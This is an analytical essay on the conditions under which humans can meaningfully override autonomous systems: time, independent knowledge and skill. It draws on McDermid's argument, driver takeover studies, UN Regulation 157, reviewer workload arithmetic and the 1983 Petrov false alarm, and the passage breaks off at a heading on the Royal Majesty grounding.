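# Time, independent knowledge and practised skill as conditions for human intervention in autonomous systems

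## McDermid's argument that human override needs time, knowledge and skill

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines an autonomous system as a machine or computer program that can operate independently of human control, and points out that such systems have existed for some time. The Docklands Light Railway in London, for example, runs in surroundings that its operators largely control, with barriers to keep people off the tracks and a signalling system to govern the traffic. Self-driving cars on public roads and robots that work beside people in factories have no such protection, and their designers cannot list in advance every situation that will arise.

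Governments and international bodies commonly respond to the danger by asking that a human stay in charge. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) note that the European Union's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the OECD's AI principles all call for human oversight. They also complain that these texts leave the key terms vague.

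The vagueness matters because a person can sit beside a system and still be unable to change what it does. The electronics that control fuel injection in a car engine work far too fast for anyone to supervise each step. A programmer can watch a language model rewrite parts of a large program, but even the people who develop such a program often do not understand what a given change will do. Some jobs consist of approving decisions that a computer has already made. Manheim and Homewood describe the people in these jobs as there to tick a box, in a process never designed to respond to their judgment.

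John McDermid, a safety engineer, argued in *Human control of AI and autonomy*, a University of York blog post of 17 September 2019, that people can override an automated system only if they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. He added that their knowledge should come from a source other than the system, since otherwise their control may be an illusion. If people cannot override the system, someone has to establish before it starts that it will behave acceptably without them.

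McDermid came to the question from engineering practice. In a 2025 interview for the University of York's *Staff Spotlight*, he recalled that his first work on safety-critical software, some 40 years earlier, included analysing a 5,000-line program and investigating a computer-controlled medical device that had failed with fatal results. He has held a chair at York since 1987. He was directing the Assuring Autonomy International Programme when he wrote the post, and his York staff page says he led it from 2018 to 2023.

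### The operator as a part that has to work

Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, also at York, had raised the worry a decade earlier in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (2009). The paper describes the jobs that people do around autonomous systems, from maintaining them to rescuing them when they get stuck. One job is to stand by and step in when something goes wrong. A person in that job is a safety function, meaning a part of the design intended to prevent accidents, like a brake. Alexander and colleagues held that an engineer who relies on a person must give the same kind of argument that it will work as one who relies on a brake, and that discussions of autonomous systems often ignored or played down this obligation. They warned in particular against answering every hazard with the promise that the operator will prevent it.

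Alexander and colleagues based their argument on nuclear and chemical plants. Operators there struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods, and when they suddenly have to act, they lack the necessary understanding and practical experience. Alexander and colleagues expected supervisors of unmanned aircraft to face much the same problem. They argued that pilots and air traffic controllers avoid it because their work keeps them busy.

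Two of McDermid's conditions, knowledge and skill, are already recognisable in this description, but the 2009 paper does not turn them into a test that a designer could apply. Its advice is to start by analysing the system without any operator whose only purpose is safety, to give people duties only where the need is clear, and then to treat the machine and one responsible operator as a single system. Alexander and colleagues admit that the last step encourages everyone to think of one operator and one place to put the blame.

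It is doubtful that engineers have since acted on this point widely. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects from McDermid's own programme, in fields from ambulance services to quarrying. Only one, on an AI tool for the Welsh ambulance service, had applied a method for studying the wider system of people, tasks and organisation that the technology would enter. Alexander and colleagues had a slightly different failing in mind, because a project can examine the human operator without mapping the whole workplace. Another of the 22 developed a neural network to predict how a driver would take back control of a car, including the driver's reaction time. But if such work is rare even in a programme devoted to safety, it is unlikely to be common elsewhere.

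### The steps of the argument

McDermid's post opens by claiming that human control of AI and autonomous systems is always possible. The claim is less bold than it sounds, because he counts two different activities as control. People can intervene while the system runs, or they can judge beforehand whether it is safe, legal and ethical, and whether they understand it well enough to deploy it. So the useful question about any given system is which of these forms of control is available to the people responsible for it, and what evidence they have that this control will work.

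An intervention is a human action during operation that stops, changes or replaces what an automated system is doing or proposing. An override is an intervention that puts a human decision in place of the system's. For example, a safety driver overrides a car when she brakes for a pedestrian it has not detected, and a doctor overrides a system when he prescribes a different dose from the one it recommends.

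McDermid's central premise is that people can override an autonomous system only "where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so". He explains each condition.

- **Time.** The person needs long enough to understand what the system recommends or is about to do, and to decide whether some other course, including doing nothing, would be better.
- **Knowledge.** The person has to understand the limits of the system, the consequences of the possible actions and the ethical questions they raise, such as discrimination or a breach of privacy. Knowledge of the surroundings belongs here too, because an action that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another.
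- **Skill.** The person must be able to carry out the intervention effectively. McDermid ties this to practice: people perform familiar actions better, and they lose abilities that they seldom use.

McDermid's three conditions separate failures that the phrase "human in the loop" groups together. Someone may see exactly what is going wrong but have no time to act, or have plenty of time but not know that anything is wrong. Another person may have both the time and the understanding but not have used the controls for a year. Each failure needs a different remedy, and a designer who has been told only to keep a human involved does not know which to provide.

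McDermid adds that, to be effective, the person's knowledge should be available independently of the system, through training or separate sources of information. A judge who receives a computer's recommendation on a sentence, for instance, can also consult case law. Someone whose only source is the system risks becoming a kind of automaton who clicks "OK" whenever a proposal appears. Such a person may have enough time and know how to reject a proposal, but has no independent basis for judging it.

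When people lack any one of time, knowledge or skill, they can no longer control the system by overriding it. They can only decide whether to let it operate, and to decide responsibly, they need enough confidence beforehand in how it will behave. In some cases that confidence can rest on an automated off switch, which detects unacceptable behaviour and shuts the system down without a human. In others the system cannot safely just stop, and people need confidence that it will keep working until it reaches a minimum risk state, the safest condition available to it, such as standing still at the side of the road.

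McDermid uses "assurance" to mean "justified confidence". An operator may trust a system after a hundred shifts without incident, but assurance requires evidence that the system works as its makers claim. Engineers often present this evidence in a safety case, which McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

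McDermid asks for assurance of the human controls as well as of the machine. A company that relies on operators to intervene has to show that they will have enough time, the right knowledge from independent sources and the necessary skills. Alexander and colleagues had found this argument missing in 2009, and McDermid specifies what it must cover. He also wants the company to consider whether operators will act when they should, given evidence that people may be unable to stay focused and may be unwilling to overrule technology they have learnt to trust.

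### A strict claim and a graded one

The second of the argument's two claims is less strict than the first, though it is easy to read them as equally strict.

McDermid writes that people can override a system "only" where they have enough time, sufficient knowledge and the required skills. Each of the three is therefore necessary, and a person who lacks any one of them cannot override the system. McDermid never says that the three together are sufficient, and his remarks on concentration and misplaced trust suggest that he does not think they are.

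McDermid's wording on independent knowledge is looser. He says the knowledge "should" be independent, and that without this there is "a real risk" that control "might be" illusory. He adds that the more the knowledge depends on the system, the greater the need to assure the system rather than the human's ability to control it.

A supervisor on shore who sees a crewless ship's surroundings only through the picture its software has put together will miss any vessel the software misses. A feed from a coastal radar would let her catch some of those errors, and a telephone line to the harbour authority would let her catch a few more. With each addition, others can rely on her more to notice a mistake, and the owners need less evidence that the software will not make one. Because this change is gradual, it would be odd to say that she passes from no control to full control at some point.

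The far end of McDermid's scale is a human who can switch a system off but has no independent means of knowing whether to do so. He thinks it appropriate to demand about the same level of assurance in this case as for an automated off switch. An owner therefore cannot justify lighter testing by pointing to a supervisor in the control room if everything the supervisor knows comes from the system's own screen.

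The two claims have different consequences for a designer. If operators have two seconds and need ten, no amount of evidence about the software will make them a working safeguard, and the designer has to give them more time or stop relying on them. If operators depend partly on the system for their knowledge, the designer can give them separate sources, gather stronger evidence about the system, or do some of both. The claims also differ in what would count against them. One clear case of a person reliably overriding a system without, for example, the relevant skills would refute the strict claim, while the graded claim would survive many cases in which people with little independent knowledge happened to intervene well.

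### Control, oversight and the need to intervene

Manheim, of the Technion in Israel, and Homewood, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, define control more narrowly than McDermid does. They use the word for technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight, on their definition, takes place after the event, at the level of policy and governance, or both. They draw partly on research about company boards, in which control means the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

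The distinction between oversight and control is hard to maintain in practice, as Manheim and Homewood partly concede. Their category of active oversight includes people who monitor a system in real time and step in, which looks very like control. They give the example of a worker who checks products at the end of an automated production line. The worker oversees the system from outside if the system is defined as the production line alone, but is one of its controls if the system also includes the worker. They think this choice can affect how a firm manages the system, but it does not affect whether the worker can spot a faulty part before it leaves the building.

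It is more workable to distinguish oversight, intervention and control by what people do. Oversight is watching and reviewing a system's behaviour, as it happens or afterwards. Intervention is acting on that behaviour. Control is the broader capacity to determine what the system does or whether it runs at all, and it includes both the operator's override and the earlier decision to deploy. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to intervention or control. Manheim and Homewood likewise say that preventative oversight ultimately requires control.

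Manheim and Homewood's disagreement with McDermid is therefore partly verbal. He says that human control is always possible, while they say that meaningful control or supervision may be impossible for a given system. McDermid's claim holds because he counts refusing to deploy a system as control, and people can in principle always refuse. Manheim and Homewood classify governance decisions as oversight. But a substantive disagreement remains once someone has decided to go ahead. McDermid, writing in 2019, presents the alternatives to human override as largely classical engineering, though harder when a system learns. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can identify all the risks of the most advanced AI systems in advance. If they are right, it may be impossible to gain the confidence in those systems that McDermid requires before deployment, and his own argument would then imply that the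 responsible course is to keep them switched off.

York's own method for classifying systems now includes the distinction between intervention and oversight. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), whose sixteen authors include McDermid, rates AI systems from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, instead of on the single scale of "levels of autonomy" that many industries use. Two of the eight concern human control. Independence from intervention is the degree to which a system can, and is meant to, achieve its objectives without an operator stepping in. Independence from oversight is the degree to which its owners allow it to work without constant monitoring by operators or users.

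| Level | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People must intervene continuously for the system to function at all | People must monitor it continuously |
| 1 | It needs frequent intervention to function adequately, or only informs human decisions | People must check it regularly while it runs |
| 2 | It needs occasional intervention to function at its best, or directs human decisions | People check it while it runs only in exceptional circumstances, typically when the system prompts them |
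| 3 | It needs minimal intervention, and only for extended operation | People assess it at the end of each mission |
| 4 | It needs only occasional intervention, even for extended operation | People audit it regularly, after the fact |
| 5 | It needs no intervention in any intended context | People audit it only to investigate accidents and incidents |

Porter and colleagues keep the two apart because a system may need very little intervention while the law still requires somebody to watch it closely. A single scale has no separate place for this combination, although many people who supervise automation work this way, spending hours watching a system that hardly ever needs them.

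The first scale records how often a system needs help and the second how closely people have to watch it, but neither measures whether an intervention would succeed. A crewless vessel could score 4 for independence from intervention whether its supervisor ashore is well able to take over or has not steered a ship in years. If anything, a high score is a reason to look harder at the supervisor, since people who rarely need to intervene get little practice. Level 2 on the oversight scale raises a similar doubt about knowledge, because the human check typically begins when the system requests it, and a mistake the system has not detected will not trigger a request.

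## Time: whether a person can understand and act before harm occurs

An operator can intervene in time only if the required time is no longer than the available time. The available time runs from the first cue a person could notice to the last moment when acting can still prevent the harm. The required time is how long the person needs to notice the cue, understand the situation, decide what to do and do it, plus the time the system takes to respond.

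### Measuring the two intervals

Suppose a tank in a chemical plant will overflow ten minutes after an alarm sounds, and the valve feeding it takes two minutes to close. The available time is ten minutes, but the operator has only eight to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, choose a remedy and press the button. An engineer could also reasonably count the available time as eight minutes, since pressing the button any later is useless, but must then leave the valve's two minutes out of the required time. To avoid counting the valve's closing time twice, "acting" in the definition of available time should mean that the intervention has taken effect.

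The start of the interval is easier to get wrong than the end. The interval starts when the problem first produces something the operator can see or hear from where she sits. If a log later shows that a sensor had been drifting for an hour before then, an investigator may wrongly conclude that she had an hour to act.

The time condition in McDermid's University of York post is demanding mainly because it includes understanding, which usually takes far longer than reacting. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by De Winter, Stanton and others in which people braked an average of 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. They already knew what the sign meant and how to respond, so they had nothing to work out.

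An operator who overrides a system needs time to understand what is wrong and decide what to do instead. A doctor can click "reject" within a second of seeing a proposed dose, but her rejection is no better informed than an automatic approval unless she has looked at the patient's record, seen what is wrong with the dose and thought of a better one. That may take minutes. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) adopts a definition of meaningful human control that requires people to be able to make informed choices "within adequate timeframes". Operators need less time to understand the problem where stopping is always safe, as with the emergency stop on many factory machines.

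Training can shorten some parts of the time a person needs to understand and act more than others. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on autonomous weapons, Devitt (2023) argues that practice can speed up responses that follow a rule of thumb, at least to a point, but that reflective reasoning cannot be accelerated. She relies on a distinction between fast and slow thinking that she admits is controversial, and she offers no measurements of operators. Still, if she is even roughly right, a company that trains its operators to respond in half the time should check whether they are skipping reflective reasoning to do so.

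### Why the average operator is the wrong one to test

People differ in how long they need to understand a situation and act, and the same person is slower on some days than on others. An engineer therefore has to estimate how often the time needed will exceed the time available.

Take an invented case in which operators have 10 seconds. Their required time follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. On the clock itself the curve is lopsided: most times bunch together at the fast end, and a long tail of slow ones stretches out to the right. Let the median be 6 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.5. If T is the required time and Z is a standard normal variable, the share of operators who are too late is

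P(T > 10) = P(Z > ln(10/6) / 0.5) = P(Z > 1.02) ≈ 0.15

About 15% of operators fail to act in time, although the median operator has 4 seconds to spare. The mean response time, 6.8 seconds, is also within the time available. A designer can use the same distribution to work out how much time would be needed to cover more of the operators.

| Share of operators who act in time | Available time they need |
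|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 seconds |
| 85% | 10.1 seconds |
| 95% | 13.7 seconds |
| 99% | 19.2 seconds |
| 99.9% | 28.1 seconds |

A designer can also reduce the share of late operators by making response times less variable. If she halves the log standard deviation to 0.25 and leaves the median at 6 seconds, the share falls from 15% to about 2%. Making everyone faster would achieve the same result only if the median fell to 3.6 seconds. Finding out what delays the slowest people, such as a confusing screen or a badly placed control, may well be easier than cutting everyone's time by 40%.

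Small trials often miss the slowest operators. If one operator in a hundred is too slow, a trial with 20 people has an 82% chance of including no one who is too slow. A company would need about 300 independent trials without a late response to show with 95% confidence that the true rate of late responses is below 1%. Few experiments on handing control back to people are close to that size. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the studies they reviewed had about 20 participants.

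### Takeover times in automated cars

The best evidence on required time comes from cars that drive themselves until they need the driver to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them either to watch the automation or to read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take the wheel in non-urgent conditions. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at a simulated 70 mph. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Reading the newspaper generally made drivers slower and their times more variable. Stanton concluded that designers should design for the full range of times rather than the mean or median.

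The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but did not necessarily need that long. The drivers were in no hurry, and some may have finished a paragraph before responding. However, the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, which probably made the drivers quicker than real drivers would be, because they had no time to forget about the car. A driver who has read undisturbed for an hour may take longer to respond.

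Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants and 520 average times for drivers to take over from automated driving. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Urgency accounted for much of the variation. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations, such as an obstacle no more than 8 seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency. Within single experiments, too, drivers who had longer to respond took an average of 1.35 seconds more. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what drivers are able to do from what they are motivated to do. Drivers with more time check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel.

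This explains part of the gap between 2.72 seconds and 25.7, but it does not make 2.72 seconds a safe allowance, because that figure is an average of averages and the drivers who crash are those in the slow tail. Zhang and colleagues make the same point and decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data. They found that the mean and standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow drivers down also tend to make their takeover times more variable. In the 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If takeover times are lognormal, that ratio implies a log standard deviation of about 0.48, close to the 0.5 in the invented example.

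The experiments also understate how long drivers take to respond, for several reasons. The averages exclude participants who never responded. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over, and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions. Nearly all the driving took place in simulators, although this may have the opposite effect, since people who know they cannot be hurt have less reason to hurry. Of the 520 averages, 486 come from conditions in which the car issued a takeover request. There is much less evidence on how long drivers take when the car does not detect a problem and they have to notice it themselves.

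For McDermid's condition, the main difficulty is that takeover time can end before the driver understands the situation. It ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Many laboratories stop the clock once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10% of its travel, and a driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues note several experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered violently, and warn that a short takeover time may indicate danger. Eriksson raised a similar concern about giving drivers only seven seconds in ordinary traffic, where a rushed driver who swerves or brakes hard endangers other people.

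The known ways to speed up takeovers do little about this, because they mostly help drivers notice the request and move. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when the request included sound or vibration than when it was only visual, though few studies made this comparison. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, which is a good reason to forbid handheld devices. Surrounding traffic added about half a second, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the time drivers need to look around and assess the situation. Half a second seems very little time to understand a busy motorway. It is more likely that many drivers start steering before they fully understand the situation, and that their required time in McDermid's sense is therefore longer than any figure in these studies.

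### Ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

Zhang and colleagues nonetheless summarise earlier reviews that suggested specific times. Radlmayr and Bengler judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds adequate. International law also uses 10 seconds. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads without further input from the driver. In the version that took effect in January 2023, a system that needs the driver to take over issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system must wait until at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, which stops the car in the safest place it can reach.

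In the invented example, 10 seconds left 15% of people too late to prevent the harm. Under Regulation 157, the same 15% would find their car slowing down with its hazard lights on, and they could still take over. The 10 seconds is the shortest time the car must normally wait before slowing down, and the safety of anyone who responds later depends on the car's ability to continue without them. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally use in this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the car can cope without the driver for about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre.

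For events the system knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, the demand for the driver to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. For a surprise such as a fallen load, the demand comes when the system detects it, and the car must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure of the car or its lane-keeping system, the manoeuvre may begin at once, and the regulation allows for the system being unable to meet all its other requirements. The driver could then have very little time to act when intervention is most needed.

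Regulation 157 also partly distinguishes a driver who is holding the wheel from one who is ready to drive. Taking hold of the wheel after a demand to take over does not by itself switch the system off. The car must first confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. A driver can still override the system by steering firmly enough, but the force needed must vary with how attentive the driver appears to be. An eye camera cannot establish that a driver understands what they are looking at, but it is a better check than 2 degrees of steering.

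The rules around Regulation 157 are changing. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records the adoption of Supplement 4, which concerns restarts and lane changes, in *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025). In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would remove lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157, so its 10-second minimum would no longer apply to them.

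### Time per case when the decisions keep coming

A driver may have to take over once in a journey, but people who review a computer's decisions on loans, benefit claims or suspicious payments face a stream of cases that may not be urgent individually. The time they have for each case depends on their workload. A rough estimate is the number of hours a reviewer spends on reviewing divided by the number of cases that arrive in those hours.

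Suppose a reviewer works seven hours a day and receives 420 cases, which leaves one minute for each. A colleague with no quota, asked to check a few cases properly, spends six minutes on each, opening the file, reading the evidence and comparing it with the computer's proposal. At that pace, the reviewer can check 70 cases a day, or one in six. Even a conscientious reviewer will sign the other 350 with almost no checking. The employer can hire five more reviewers, cut the number of cases or admit that people check only a sample.

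The employer could fairly reply that most cases may be easy and that an experienced reviewer may clear them at a glance. If 90% of the 420 cases take 20 seconds and the rest take the full six minutes, the work takes 6.3 hours and fits comfortably into the day. But the reviewer would have to recognise within 20 seconds which cases need six minutes, and an applicant whose income the computer has misread will look like any other until somebody opens the payslips. The average time per case therefore does not settle whether the reviewer has enough time, but it gives an auditor reason to ask for evidence that the quick glance picks out the right cases. The employer could get this evidence by having someone check a random sample of the quickly approved cases in full.

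People who supervise several machines at once face a mixture of the two problems, and Devitt counts the parallel operation of many systems among the main difficulties for human responsibility. If one person supervises ten delivery robots, and each needs two minutes of help about once an hour, the supervisor is busy for only about 20 minutes in the hour. But if the requests come at random, nearly a third of them will arrive while the supervisor is helping another robot, and those robots will wait a minute or more on average. This wait is part of the time required for intervention, but a trial with one supervisor and one robot would not reveal it.

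### Whether designers can create more time

If people have too little time to understand and act before harm occurs, a designer can slow the system down, warn them earlier or make the system wait for approval. All three can work, but their drawbacks differ considerably.

Slowing down is the most direct way to give a person more time. If a car's sensors can see 200 metres ahead, the car reaches the edge of what it can see in 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h and in 12 seconds at 60 km/h. The original text of Regulation 157 limited lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h. The later version allows 130 km/h, but above 60 the car must be able to change lanes by itself during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The regulators gave up some time and required a more capable machine in return. Slowing down a delivery robot adds a few minutes per parcel, but slowing down a system that intercepts missiles would prevent it from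 doing its job.

An earlier warning doesn't require the machine to slow down, but it does require paying for longer-range sensors or for cars that exchange data with one another, both of which Zhang and colleagues suggest. People also use some of the time they gain. In the earlier studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, drivers given 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds took 3.04. The second group used nearly half of the 4 extra seconds, which left about 2.1 as additional margin. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments. The time the drivers used was not necessarily wasted, since people with longer to respond tend to take over better. The more serious problem is that predictions become less certain the further ahead a system makes them, so it will more often warn of things that never happen. People who have answered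 a dozen false alarms are likely to respond more slowly to the next warning.

Holding an action until a person approves it gives that person as long as they like to decide. This suits actions that can wait, such as a large bank transfer or the deletion of a database, but it doesn't increase the number of cases a reviewer can check. If the 420 daily cases must all wait for a proper check and the reviewer clears 70, the queue grows by 350 a day. The reviewer's manager, the customers and probably the reviewer will soon want faster checks. Holding works as a safeguard only if the employer pays for enough reviewers or reserves it for the few actions that warrant it.

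Waiting can also do harm. A car in the fast lane cannot pause while its driver considers the options, and a patient may get worse while a treatment sits in a queue. Devitt proposes a different way to find time for systems like the weapons she writes about. Commanders would study a fast system in simulations slowed down enough for people to follow each decision, then authorise in advance what it may do. They would do so in a document she models on the advance care directives that patients sign before they lose the ability to choose. Her proposal gives people as long as they need to think, but only before the system is running. If the system then meets a situation that nobody foresaw, the commander has no extra time to correct it.

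## Knowledge that does not come from the system

Extra time helps people only if they can use it to find something out. A reviewer who has an hour for each case but can see only the system's answer will learn little in that time.

People can learn some of what McDermid's University of York post says they need to know, such as the system's limits, before they start work. A pharmacist's training covers which doses are dangerous, and a colleague can warn her that a particular dosing program does badly with children. This general knowledge applies to every case. She also needs case-specific knowledge, such as the fact that this patient is six years old and weighs 19 kg, because the warning about children is useless if she cannot find out the patient's age.

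Ethical issues, which are also on McDermid's list, are harder to know about because many are invisible in a single case. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, gives the example of a language model that calls one ethnic group's behaviour "aggressive" and another's "distressed". An officer who reads one report cannot tell that the model would have used the other word for someone from the other group. Somebody has to compare many reports to find that out. An employer who wants reviewers to prevent discrimination therefore has to commission the comparison and give them the results.

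### Degrees of independence

A source can be independent of a system in some respects but not others. Suppose a hospital program calculates a dose from a patient's weight, which a nurse has read off a scale and typed in. Another nurse could check the dose in several ways.

| How the second nurse checks | What she shares with the program | What she can catch | What she will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
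| Reads the dose on the screen | The display | A dose that would be absurd for anyone | A plausible dose that is wrong |
| Recalculates it from the recorded weight | The data | Also a miscalculation | A weight that someone mistyped |
| Weighs the patient again on the same scale | The sensor | Also a mistyped weight | A scale that reads 10 kg too heavy |
| Uses a different scale but the same formula | The method of interpretation | Also a faulty scale | A formula that does not suit this patient |

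A specialist who measured the amount of drug in the patient's blood would share none of these with the program. But her test costs more and takes longer, and the hospital may not need it. If technicians test the scales every week and typing errors are common, weighing the patient again on the same scale removes most of the risk. For any check, it is useful to find out which single fault would make both the system and the person checking it wrong.

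General knowledge can depend on the system too. A nurse who has spent five years approving the program's doses may have learnt from the program what a normal dose looks like. If it has always given elderly patients slightly too much, the right dose may now look too small to her.

### Why a reviewer needs another source

There is a formal reason why a person who depends entirely on a system's output cannot correct it. Let x be everything a reviewer knows about a case, all of it from the system, and let the correct answer be yes or no. Cases with the same x look identical to her. Whether she decides by rule, by hunch or by tossing a coin, she cannot pick out the ones where the answer is yes. If she says yes to a share a of the cases that look like x, her chance of being right about them is

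a × P(yes | x) + (1 − a) × P(no | x)

This is a weighted average of two probabilities, so it cannot exceed the larger one. A fixed rule that gives the more probable answer for each x achieves that maximum, so no pattern of overriding can beat it. A programmer could build that rule into the system.

General knowledge can still help. A pharmacist who sees only a recommended dose may know that it would kill anyone. She is then applying a fixed rule, and she is useful as long as nobody has programmed that rule into the system. But the rule only lets her catch doses that look wrong, so to catch a wrong dose that looks right, she needs to know something about the patient besides the recommended dose.

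Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong but look just like the rest. Assume that accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one are equally harmful. Someone who accepts every recommendation makes 900 right decisions. A reviewer with another source of information who catches 70% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct recommendations fixes 70 decisions and spoils 45, so she makes 925 right decisions. A reviewer with no other source who overrides 10% of the recommendations at random will, on average, fix 10 and spoil 90, which leaves 820 right decisions.

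Let h be the hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she overrides. With W wrong outputs and R right ones, overriding helps only if

hW > fR, or equivalently h / f > R / W

In the example, R / W is 9. The reviewer with another source has a ratio of 14, and the blind reviewer has a ratio of 1 because he overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. Both reviewers do worse when the system improves.

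| Reviewer | Right decisions if 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong | Right decisions if 10 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 990 |
| Has another source | 925 | about 948 |
| Overrides 10% blindly | 820 | 892 |

When only 1% of outputs are wrong, R / W rises to 99, and even the well-informed reviewer does harm, correcting 7 errors but spoiling about 50 correct outputs. She corrects as many outputs as she spoils when about 6.7% are wrong. An independent source therefore justifies an override only if it is also accurate enough for the system it is correcting. A reviewer who helped when a system was new may do harm as it improves.

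She is still worth employing at the 1% error rate if accepting a wrong output does more than about seven times as much damage as overriding a right one. She can also investigate a case when she disagrees with the output, instead of overriding it at once. She disagrees with about 57 outputs in 1,000, and checking those thoroughly takes far less work than checking all 1,000.

### Sentencing

McDermid's sentencing example treats the judge and case law as independent sources of knowledge, and for much of the decision they are. Case law shows how courts have generally dealt with similar offences. The trial gives the judge knowledge of the particular defendant, who may, for instance, have started addiction treatment that the program has no field to record. Relins and Birks similarly argue that oversight of narrow, purpose-built AI can work because the person judges whether the output makes sense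 in a wider context, rather than checking the program's workings.

But the judge is probably less independent of the program than McDermid suggests. Both may use the same criminal record, and if it contains another man's conviction, both will repeat the error unless the defendant or his lawyer objects. If developers trained the program on past sentences that were too harsh on one group, its recommendations will tend to be too harsh as well, and a judge who compares them with precedent will find that they agree.

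The judge's knowledge also equips her to assess some parts of the recommendation better than others. If the program recommends a long sentence because it estimates a 60% chance of reoffending, she cannot learn from the trial or the precedents whether the figure should be 40%. She may have good grounds for rejecting the sentence as unjust but very little basis for correcting the forecast, and describing her as "in control" of the system hides this difference.

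### Petrov and the satellite warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Reports of four more followed. His centre had to validate such warnings, which came from satellites that the Soviet Union had added to its warning system that year. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight caused the false reports. The sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite, and the reflections resembled the glow of missile exhaust.

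Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls telephoning the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction. In both accounts he treated the warning as false. One reason was that he believed the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellite technology, according to Physics Today. He told the BBC that he was suspicious because the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly, and that radar operators had registered no missiles.

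The radar report was the only case-specific evidence from another source, and it was weaker than it sounds. Forden and colleagues explain that ground radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning where the satellites might give 30. If the operators were using those radars, their screens would also have been empty during the first part of a real attack. Like the blind reviewer, they would have been unable to tell the two cases apart from what they saw at that stage.

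Petrov's belief about how a war would start was independent of the satellites, but it was not especially safe to rely on. In January 1995 Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled an American submarine missile. Forden and colleagues point out that even a single missile on that path could have been meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. Petrov told the BBC that he put the odds at 50-50 and was never certain. His case shows that someone with partly independent knowledge can be right to overrule a computer. It is poor evidence that such people are reliably right, since an officer with the same beliefs would also have dismissed a real attack that began with five missiles.

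An American false alarm of 9 November 1979 is a better model for designers. A training tape simulating a massive Soviet attack had ended up in a command-centre computer, and missile crews prepared to launch. Before deciding on a response, American leaders checked raw data from their own warning satellites, which showed no launches. The tape did not affect this data, but a real attack would have shown up in it. Checking the data was also standard procedure, whereas Petrov's protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts.

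The Soviet Union apparently improved its own system in a similar way. Forden and colleagues believe that from 1984 it kept a second satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one would always have a view of the missile fields free of reflected sunlight. The second satellite could provide an independent check even with the same kind of sensor, because sunlight could not cause false readings in both satellites at once.

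### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

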